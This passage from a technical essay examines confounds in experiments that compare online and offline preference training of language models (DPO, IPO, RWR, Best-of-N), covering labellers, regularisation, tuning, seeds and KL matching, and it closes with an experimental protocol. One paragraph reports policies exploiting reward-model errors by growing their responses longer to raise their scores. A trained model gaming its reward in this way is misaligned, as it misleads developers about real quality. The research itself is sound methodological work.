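Changing the source of the responses reduced forgetting even with a loss that never pushes any response down, so this benefit does not require the push-down term. Some of the improvement may come from less repetition, because the model trained on new responses each epoch instead of one fixed set. Reinforcement learning still caused the least forgetting, and either its fresher samples or its push-down term could explain the remaining difference.

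The supervised model trained on responses saved from another run and still forgot less. Tang and colleagues found something similar for reward, when Best-of-2 did about as well on shuffled data from an online run as on fresh samples. In both cases, a model trained with a positive-only loss got much of the benefit from having suitable responses, without generating them itself at each step.

Training on fresh samples doesn't always preserve a model's existing skills. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama with online DPO on chat prompts alone, its chat scores rose but its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and maths together raised maths accuracy to 57.3%. They did not report maths accuracy for the model trained offline on chat, so fresh samples may still have prevented a larger drop.

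### From right answers to human preferences

The evidence on sample age applies fairly well to learned rewards. Noukhovitch and colleagues used a reward model for summaries, and Lanchantin and colleagues found a similar benefit from refreshing with a reward model for chat as with a maths checker. But the safe interval between refreshes may differ. Refreshing every 100 updates worked on maths but was unstable on chat, where the policy went through all the prompts in 32 updates and the training settings also differed.

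The evidence on wrong answers is harder to apply to other tasks, because Xiong and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues trained only on maths. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a checker fixes which responses count as bad, while a reward model usually doesn't. A summary that scores 6 gets a negative multiplier in a batch that averages 7 and a positive one in a batch that averages 5. Leaving out bad responses then means leaving out those below the batch average, so whether a response is left out depends on its batch.

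A rejected response in a preference dataset may also be perfectly usable, so lowering its probability can make the model less likely to produce good text. A wrong final answer has little value, even if some of the reasoning before it was sound. Variety is also more useful when answers can be checked. A developer with a checker can generate 256 answers and pick out a right one, but a chat user normally sees one response, and choosing the best of many requires a reward model that can be wrong.

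Training with a reward model can exploit the model's errors, a risk that checking responses against exact answers mostly avoids. In the chat runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, responses grew longer under online training because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores, and the researchers had to correct for length when choosing a checkpoint for each policy. Online training can keep finding such errors because it keeps drawing fresh samples, so a higher training reward in a preference experiment is weaker evidence of better responses than higher accuracy is on maths problems.

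## Confounds to check before believing a result

A confound is anything that changes along with the factor under test and could produce the same difference in results. Moving from a fixed dataset to fresh samples can also change the judge, the quality of the responses and how often the policy sees each one. Adding a negative gradient can also change the regularisation and the size of each update. Some of these changes exaggerate a factor's effect and others hide it, so a reader has to work out the direction of each.

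### Labels

Preference datasets usually come with labels, but fresh samples need new ones, so changing the source of the responses often changes the labeller too. In Tang and colleagues' main comparison, the proxy model labelled the online pairs, while the gold model labelled the fixed pairs and judged the final policies. This favours offline training, because the offline policies learned from the evaluator's own labels rather than an approximation of them, so it can't explain why online training did better.

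The test with shuffled online data is complicated by a change of labeller, because replacing the original pairs changed both the responses and the source of their labels. Results under IPO barely improved on most datasets, but the new responses may have helped while the less accurate labels did harm. The proxy model that supplied the labels also became less accurate during the online run, as the policy's responses became less like the pairs it had trained on, so responses from late in the run had the least reliable labels.

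Labelling errors can create a false interaction because they affect the two kinds of loss differently. Suppose a prompt has one good and one bad response, the reference policy gives each half the time, and every training pair contains both. A labeller picks the good one 80% of the time, with random mistakes. Best-of-2 trains the policy to imitate the labeller's picks, so the policy ends up giving the good response 80% of the time. IPO with a target of 5 pulls the log-probability gap between the good and bad responses towards +5 in 80% of pairs and towards −5 in the rest. The gap settles at 3, so the policy gives the good response 95% of the time. With perfect labels, the two policies would reach 100% and 99%. The errors therefore lower the Best-of-2 result by 20 points and the IPO result by only 4. Switching both losses from perfect labels to these would produce a 16-point interaction with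 no change in the training responses.

An experimenter can detect the problem by having both labellers judge the same few hundred pairs, taken from each source and from several stages of training, and measuring how often they agree. The remedy is to use one labeller throughout, which here means relabelling the original pairs with the proxy model so that the original and shuffled datasets differ only in their responses.

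The result can also depend on which model judges the final policies. Zhang and colleagues labelled all their DPO pairs with a reward model built on Qwen3-8B, then had two models compare each DPO policy with its starting version. With a Qwen3.6 judge, aya-3B after DPO had win rates of 55% to 66% across all seven languages. With a Magistral judge, its win rates were 47% to 55%, with two languages below half. Biases shared by the Qwen models could explain part of the difference, although Magistral was also less accurate on a multilingual test of judges (78.9% against 90.8%). Using a judge from a different model family than the labeller makes shared biases less likely.

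### Regularisation

IPO regularises the policy towards the reference policy, but Best-of-2, as Tang and colleagues define it, does not. Switching between these losses therefore changes the regularisation as well as the term that lowers the probability of rejected responses.

The direction of the bias depends on how long training lasts. IPO's regularisation toward the reference policy may limit its progress in a short run while Best-of-2 keeps improving, but in a long run it may prevent IPO from over-optimising as Best-of-2 does. A difference between the losses is suspect if it changes sharply with $\beta$ or shrinks when the losses are compared at equal KL divergence.

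Adding the same KL penalty to both losses looks like an easy solution, but estimating the penalty normally requires samples from the current policy. The offline runs would then also train on fresh samples, even though nobody had scored them. An alternative is to keep DPO's weight in every run and change only the multiplier $\lambda$ on the rejected response:

$$w\,(g_w - \lambda\, g_l), \qquad w = \beta\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_l) - \rho_\theta(y_w)]\big)$$

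The training code must treat $w$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives DPO, and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives a positive-only loss that still depends on the reference policy. With $\lambda = 0$, the rejected response affects only how strongly the update raises the preferred response's probability. Because $w$ still falls sooner in whichever run widens the gap between the two responses faster, the experimenter should record it.

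### Responses per prompt

When each prompt has only one response, as in the length tasks of Tajwar and colleagues, RWR has to compare that response's reward with the average reward over other prompts, some of which are easier.

Suppose the good and bad answers to an easy prompt score 9 and 8, and those to a hard prompt score 3 and 2. If a batch contains only the bad answer to the easy prompt and the good answer to the hard one, their normalised rewards are +0.71 and −0.71. At an RWR temperature of $\lambda = 1$, their weights are 2.03 and 0.49, so RWR pushes up the bad answer about four times as strongly as the good one. DPO would compare the two answers to each prompt and rank them correctly. Over many fresh samples, RWR's updates for each prompt still point the right way on average, but they are noisier, and easy prompts have more influence. Attributing the whole difference between RWR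 and DPO to the push-down term is therefore a mistake, because some of it comes from comparing answers to the same prompt.

Sampling more responses per prompt can also favour a positive-only method. Tajwar and colleagues tried 4 and 10 responses per prompt for their repeated best-of-N training. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.56 for the better of two. Best-of-10 training could therefore beat a pairwise contrastive loss simply by choosing from more candidates.

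A quick check is to halve the number of prompts in each reward-weighted regression (RWR) batch and sample two responses to each, which keeps the total number of responses the same. If RWR improves, the original comparison was unfair. To remove the confound, every loss should receive the same responses to the same prompts, and methods that use numerical rewards should subtract the prompt's average reward from each response's reward.

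### Tuning

In their language model experiments, Tajwar and colleagues list four learning rates for Pref-FT, the highest being $5 \times 10^{-6}$. For DPO, they list the same four plus $10^{-5}$, along with four values of $\beta$. If Pref-FT works best at a learning rate above $5 \times 10^{-6}$, the comparison makes DPO's negative gradient look more useful than it is.

The number of settings tried for each method also matters. If the researchers tried every combination, they tested 20 settings for DPO and 4 for Pref-FT. Suppose all the settings are equally good and their measured win rates vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best DPO result would then exceed the best Pref-FT result by about 1.7 points on average.

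Tang and colleagues tuned offline training more than online training, but they adapted their single online configuration from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on summarisation. They didn't tune it for the other tasks, although they noticed that harmlessness needed fewer updates. Online training had one of its larger leads on summarisation and one of its smaller leads on harmlessness, so these settings may explain some of the variation between datasets.

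Each method should get the same number of tuning trials. If a method's best setting is at the edge of the range searched, the range was probably too narrow and should be widened. The experimenter should choose settings on one set of prompts and report results on another. Otherwise, the chance errors that made a setting look best also inflate its final score.

### Update size

A term that pushes down the probability of rejected responses adds gradients to each update, so it can speed up training just by making the steps longer. In Tajwar and colleagues' best-of-N experiment, the term covered nine rejected responses for each preferred one, but tuning the learning rate removed much of this confound. A comparison at a single learning rate would not control for it.

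Even with Adam, two losses can move a parameter by different amounts at the same learning rate. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the gradient's recent root-mean-square size, which cancels a constant change in scale but not a change in noise. If a gradient averages 1 and its noise has a standard deviation of 3, the average step is the learning rate times $1/\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2}$, or 0.32. If the noise falls to 1, the multiplier rises to 0.71, so the less noisy loss moves the parameter more than twice as far. This favours whichever loss has less noisy gradients, whether that is the contrastive loss, whose gradients are paired, or the positive-only loss.

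Unequal step sizes show up early as a difference in KL divergence after about the first hundred updates. Dividing the push-down term by the number of rejected responses limits its size, and using a separate learning rate for each loss removes most of the remaining difference. Another test is to double the learning rate for the positive-only loss. If it then matches the contrastive loss, the push-down term was probably only making the steps larger.

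### Repeated responses

An online run generates new responses throughout training, while an offline run of the same length may use each response several times. In a standard online run by Tang and colleagues, the policy generated 256,000 responses and trained on each once. Their longest offline runs drew 640,000 pairs from a fixed dataset.

Repeating offline data lets the policy memorise individual responses, which usually biases the comparison in favour of fresh samples. When this happens, training loss keeps falling after the first pass while loss on held-out pairs stops falling or rises. Fewer offline updates would reduce the repetition but also give the offline policy less training.

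A better control is to generate a large fixed dataset from the reference policy before training, with as many responses as the online run will produce, and use each response once. Shuffled online data provides the same control if the offline run makes a single pass over it. The online and offline runs then train on the same number of responses, although the responses may still differ in variety.

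### Overlap with the reference policy

The effect of replacing a fixed dataset with on-policy samples depends on how closely the dataset resembled the reference policy's own text. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the offline data was close to on-policy at the start of training, which makes offline training look better than it would with responses unlike the model's own. Their estimate is therefore more relevant when the fixed dataset came from the model being trained than when it came from another source.

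To measure overlap, an experimenter can compare the reference policy's average log-probability per token on the dataset with its average on its own samples. If dataset responses average even 0.1 lower per token, a typical 100-token response from the dataset is about 22,000 times less likely than a typical sample of the same length. The measurement should use held-out responses from the same source as the dataset, because the reference policy may give a high probability to responses it memorised during supervised training.

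Tang and colleagues used only the training split of each dataset, so their win rates don't show how well either method works on unfamiliar prompts. Testing on new prompts shows whether the results depend on familiar ones. Generating the fixed dataset from the reference policy controls how much it overlaps with the policy's own responses at the start of training.

### Quality and length

Borrowed responses can be worse than the policy's own, which makes authorship look more important than it is. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the borrowed responses came from a smaller model sampled at a lower temperature, and both differences probably favour EuroLLM-9B's own responses. Before training, an experimenter can check for unequal quality by comparing the sources on the average score of their preferred responses and the average score gap within pairs.

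To remove the difference, the experimenter can sample both models at the same temperature and choose pairs with matching reward-model scores. For example, both models might supply a preferred response that scores about 7 and a rejected one that scores about 5 for each prompt. The experimenter then has to drop prompts for which either model has no suitable pair. Matching scores also equalises only what the reward model measures, so if the reward model overrates one model's style, that model's responses will be worse than the other's at the same score.

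Length confounds the comparison even when quality is equal, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in the preferred response by 0.01 and lowers that of every token in the rejected response by 0.01. The gap between the log-ratios is then 1 for 50-token responses and 5 for 250-token responses, and 5 is the target that Tang and colleagues used for IPO. IPO therefore stops after a smaller change per token on long responses, while Best-of-2 continues because it has no target. If fresh samples grow longer during training, the two losses will respond differently for reasons unrelated to the push-down term.

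Many judges also prefer longer answers, which favours whichever method makes responses longer. Zhang and colleagues reported length-controlled win rates, which estimate how often the judge would prefer each policy if the responses were equally long. An experimenter should also report the average length in every cell and set the same maximum length for all sources.

### Variation between runs

Two runs with identical settings can end with different win rates, so with only one run per method, a reader can't tell how much of the difference between methods comes from run-to-run variation. Tajwar and colleagues ran each bandit experiment with five random seeds, but Tang and colleagues based some of their curves on one run.

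Suppose the win rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one run in each of four cells, this variation alone gives the interaction a standard error of 6 points, so an interaction of 7 points could easily be due to chance. With five runs per cell, the standard error is 2.7 points, and the same interaction is about 2.6 standard errors from zero.

Using the same random seed in two cells won't necessarily cancel the random variation between them. Tang and colleagues found that losing one or two batches could make learning curves diverge widely, and changing the loss function or the data alters every batch. Experimenters therefore need several independent runs per cell.

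Reporting each method's best checkpoint biases the comparison toward the method with noisier results or more checkpoints, because random variation is more likely to give that method an unusually high score. Choosing the checkpoint on separate prompts removes the part of this bias that comes from evaluation noise.

### Matching on updates, compute or KL divergence

Even after these corrections, the experimenter has to decide at what point in training to compare the policies. The invented results below are for two policies trained with the same contrastive loss, one offline and one online. In this example, each online update takes four times as long because the policy has to generate its responses.

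| Updates | Offline: hours | Offline: KL | Offline: win rate | Online: hours | Online: KL | Online: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 54% | 4 | 2 | 52% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 9 | 58% | 8 | 4 | 56% |
| 4,000 | 4 | 20 | 61% | 16 | 9 | 63% |
| 8,000 | 8 | 38 | 56% | 32 | 20 | 66% |

The result depends on whether the runs are matched by updates, compute or KL divergence. Offline training leads online training by 58% to 56% after 2,000 updates, and by 61% to 52% after four hours of compute. But at a KL divergence of 9, online training leads by 63% to 58%. The comparison by updates also depends on when it is made, since online training is ahead after 4,000 updates.

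Matching methods on compute shows which is better for a team with a fixed compute budget. Matching on KL divergence shows which gains more for a given amount of drift from the reference policy. Matching on updates is harder to interpret, because an update's size and the compute it uses can differ between methods.

Whether methods are compared after equal training time or at convergence can matter a great deal. In the Skew Length experiments of Tajwar and colleagues, offline DPO converged in 0.12 hours, PPO in 7.26 and on-policy RWR in 15.5. A one-hour limit for every method would have stopped PPO and RWR long before they converged, while comparing them all at convergence gave RWR about 130 times as much time as offline DPO.

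Comparing policies at the same KL divergence can hide a real benefit of a push-down term if the term helps mainly by moving the policy further towards good responses. In the table, stopping both runs at a divergence of 4 would show online training only 2 points ahead and miss its later peak of 66%. Comparing the whole curves is therefore more informative than comparing them at a single point.

KL estimates also contain errors. Tang and colleagues sampled one response to each of 256 prompts and added up the divergence at every token. For the 3-billion-parameter policy they used only 32 prompts, which makes the standard error about 2.8 times as large if responses vary equally. Because the estimate is a sum, a policy that writes 200-token responses has twice the divergence of one that writes 100-token responses with the same change per token. Matching on total divergence therefore puts methods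 that produce longer responses at a disadvantage, and also reporting divergence per token makes this visible.

### A protocol

The procedure below applies these controls in order. Its main comparison uses three sources of responses: a fixed dataset, shuffled online data and fresh samples.

1. **Use one starting model.** Begin every run from the same supervised checkpoint, and keep that checkpoint as the reference policy throughout.
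2. **Use one labeller.** Have the same reward model label the fixed dataset and the fresh samples. Evaluate the results with a separate judge, preferably from another model family.
3. **Use the same prompts and response counts.** Sample at least two responses per prompt in every cell, with the same temperature and maximum length. Build the fixed dataset from the reference policy, and make it large enough that no run has to repeat a response.
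4. **Use one regulariser.** Give every loss the same weight $w$ defined above, with the same $\beta$, and record how $w$ changes during training.
5. **Scale the push-down coefficient.** Train with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5 and 1. If the term causes the improvement, the results should usually change steadily with $\lambda$, although too strong a push can do harm.
6. **Replay and shuffle the online data.** Save every batch from each online run. Replaying the batches in order should closely reproduce the online policy, and a failure to do so points to a hidden difference in the set-up. Then train on the same batches in random order. To separate the loss from the data it generated, also train the positive-only loss on shuffled data from the contrastive run, and the contrastive loss on shuffled data from the positive-only run.
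7. **Tune every cell equally.** Try the same number of learning rates in each cell, and extend the range if the best one lies at its edge. Use prompts that play no part in the final evaluation.
8. **Run several seeds.** Train at least five new policies per cell with the chosen settings, and use a pilot study to check whether five is enough.
9. **Report the interaction with its uncertainty.** Give the result for every cell at equal compute and along the KL curve. Then calculate how much the benefit of fresh samples over the fixed dataset changes between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$. Do the same for fresh samples over shuffled data, which isolates timing. The intervals should reflect variation between training runs as well as between prompts.

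With three sources, three values of $\lambda$ and five seeds, the main comparison takes 45 runs, not counting tuning, replays and exchanges of data between losses. Leaving out $\lambda = 0.5$ reduces this to 30. A small team would do better to use a smaller model than to drop the repeated runs, though the results may not hold for larger models.

The table applies these controls to the two 2024 experiments and to the later comparison of own and borrowed responses in *CROCO*.

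| Control | Tajwar and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One starting model | Yes, within each task | Yes, at each policy size | Yes, for each trained model |
| One labeller | On the bandit; a proxy model scores fresh samples elsewhere | No; gold labels offline, proxy labels online | Yes, for own and borrowed responses |
| Same prompts and response counts | For best-of-N with and without the push-down term; not for RWR and DPO | Same number per update; offline runs can repeat responses | Same prompts, but SFT trains on one response and DPO on two |
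| One regulariser | For best-of-N with and without the push-down term; not for Pref-FT and DPO | Within each loss, but not between IPO and Best-of-2 | No; only DPO uses a reference policy |
| Scaled push-down coefficient | On the bandit, mainly on or off | No | No |
| Replayed and shuffled data | No | Yes | No |
| Equal tuning | Same learning rates on the bandit; more settings for DPO than for Pref-FT elsewhere | No; more settings offline | Different learning rates for SFT and DPO |
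| Several seeds | Five on the bandit | Some results come from one run | Three for scoring the starting models |
| Interaction with its uncertainty | No | No | No |
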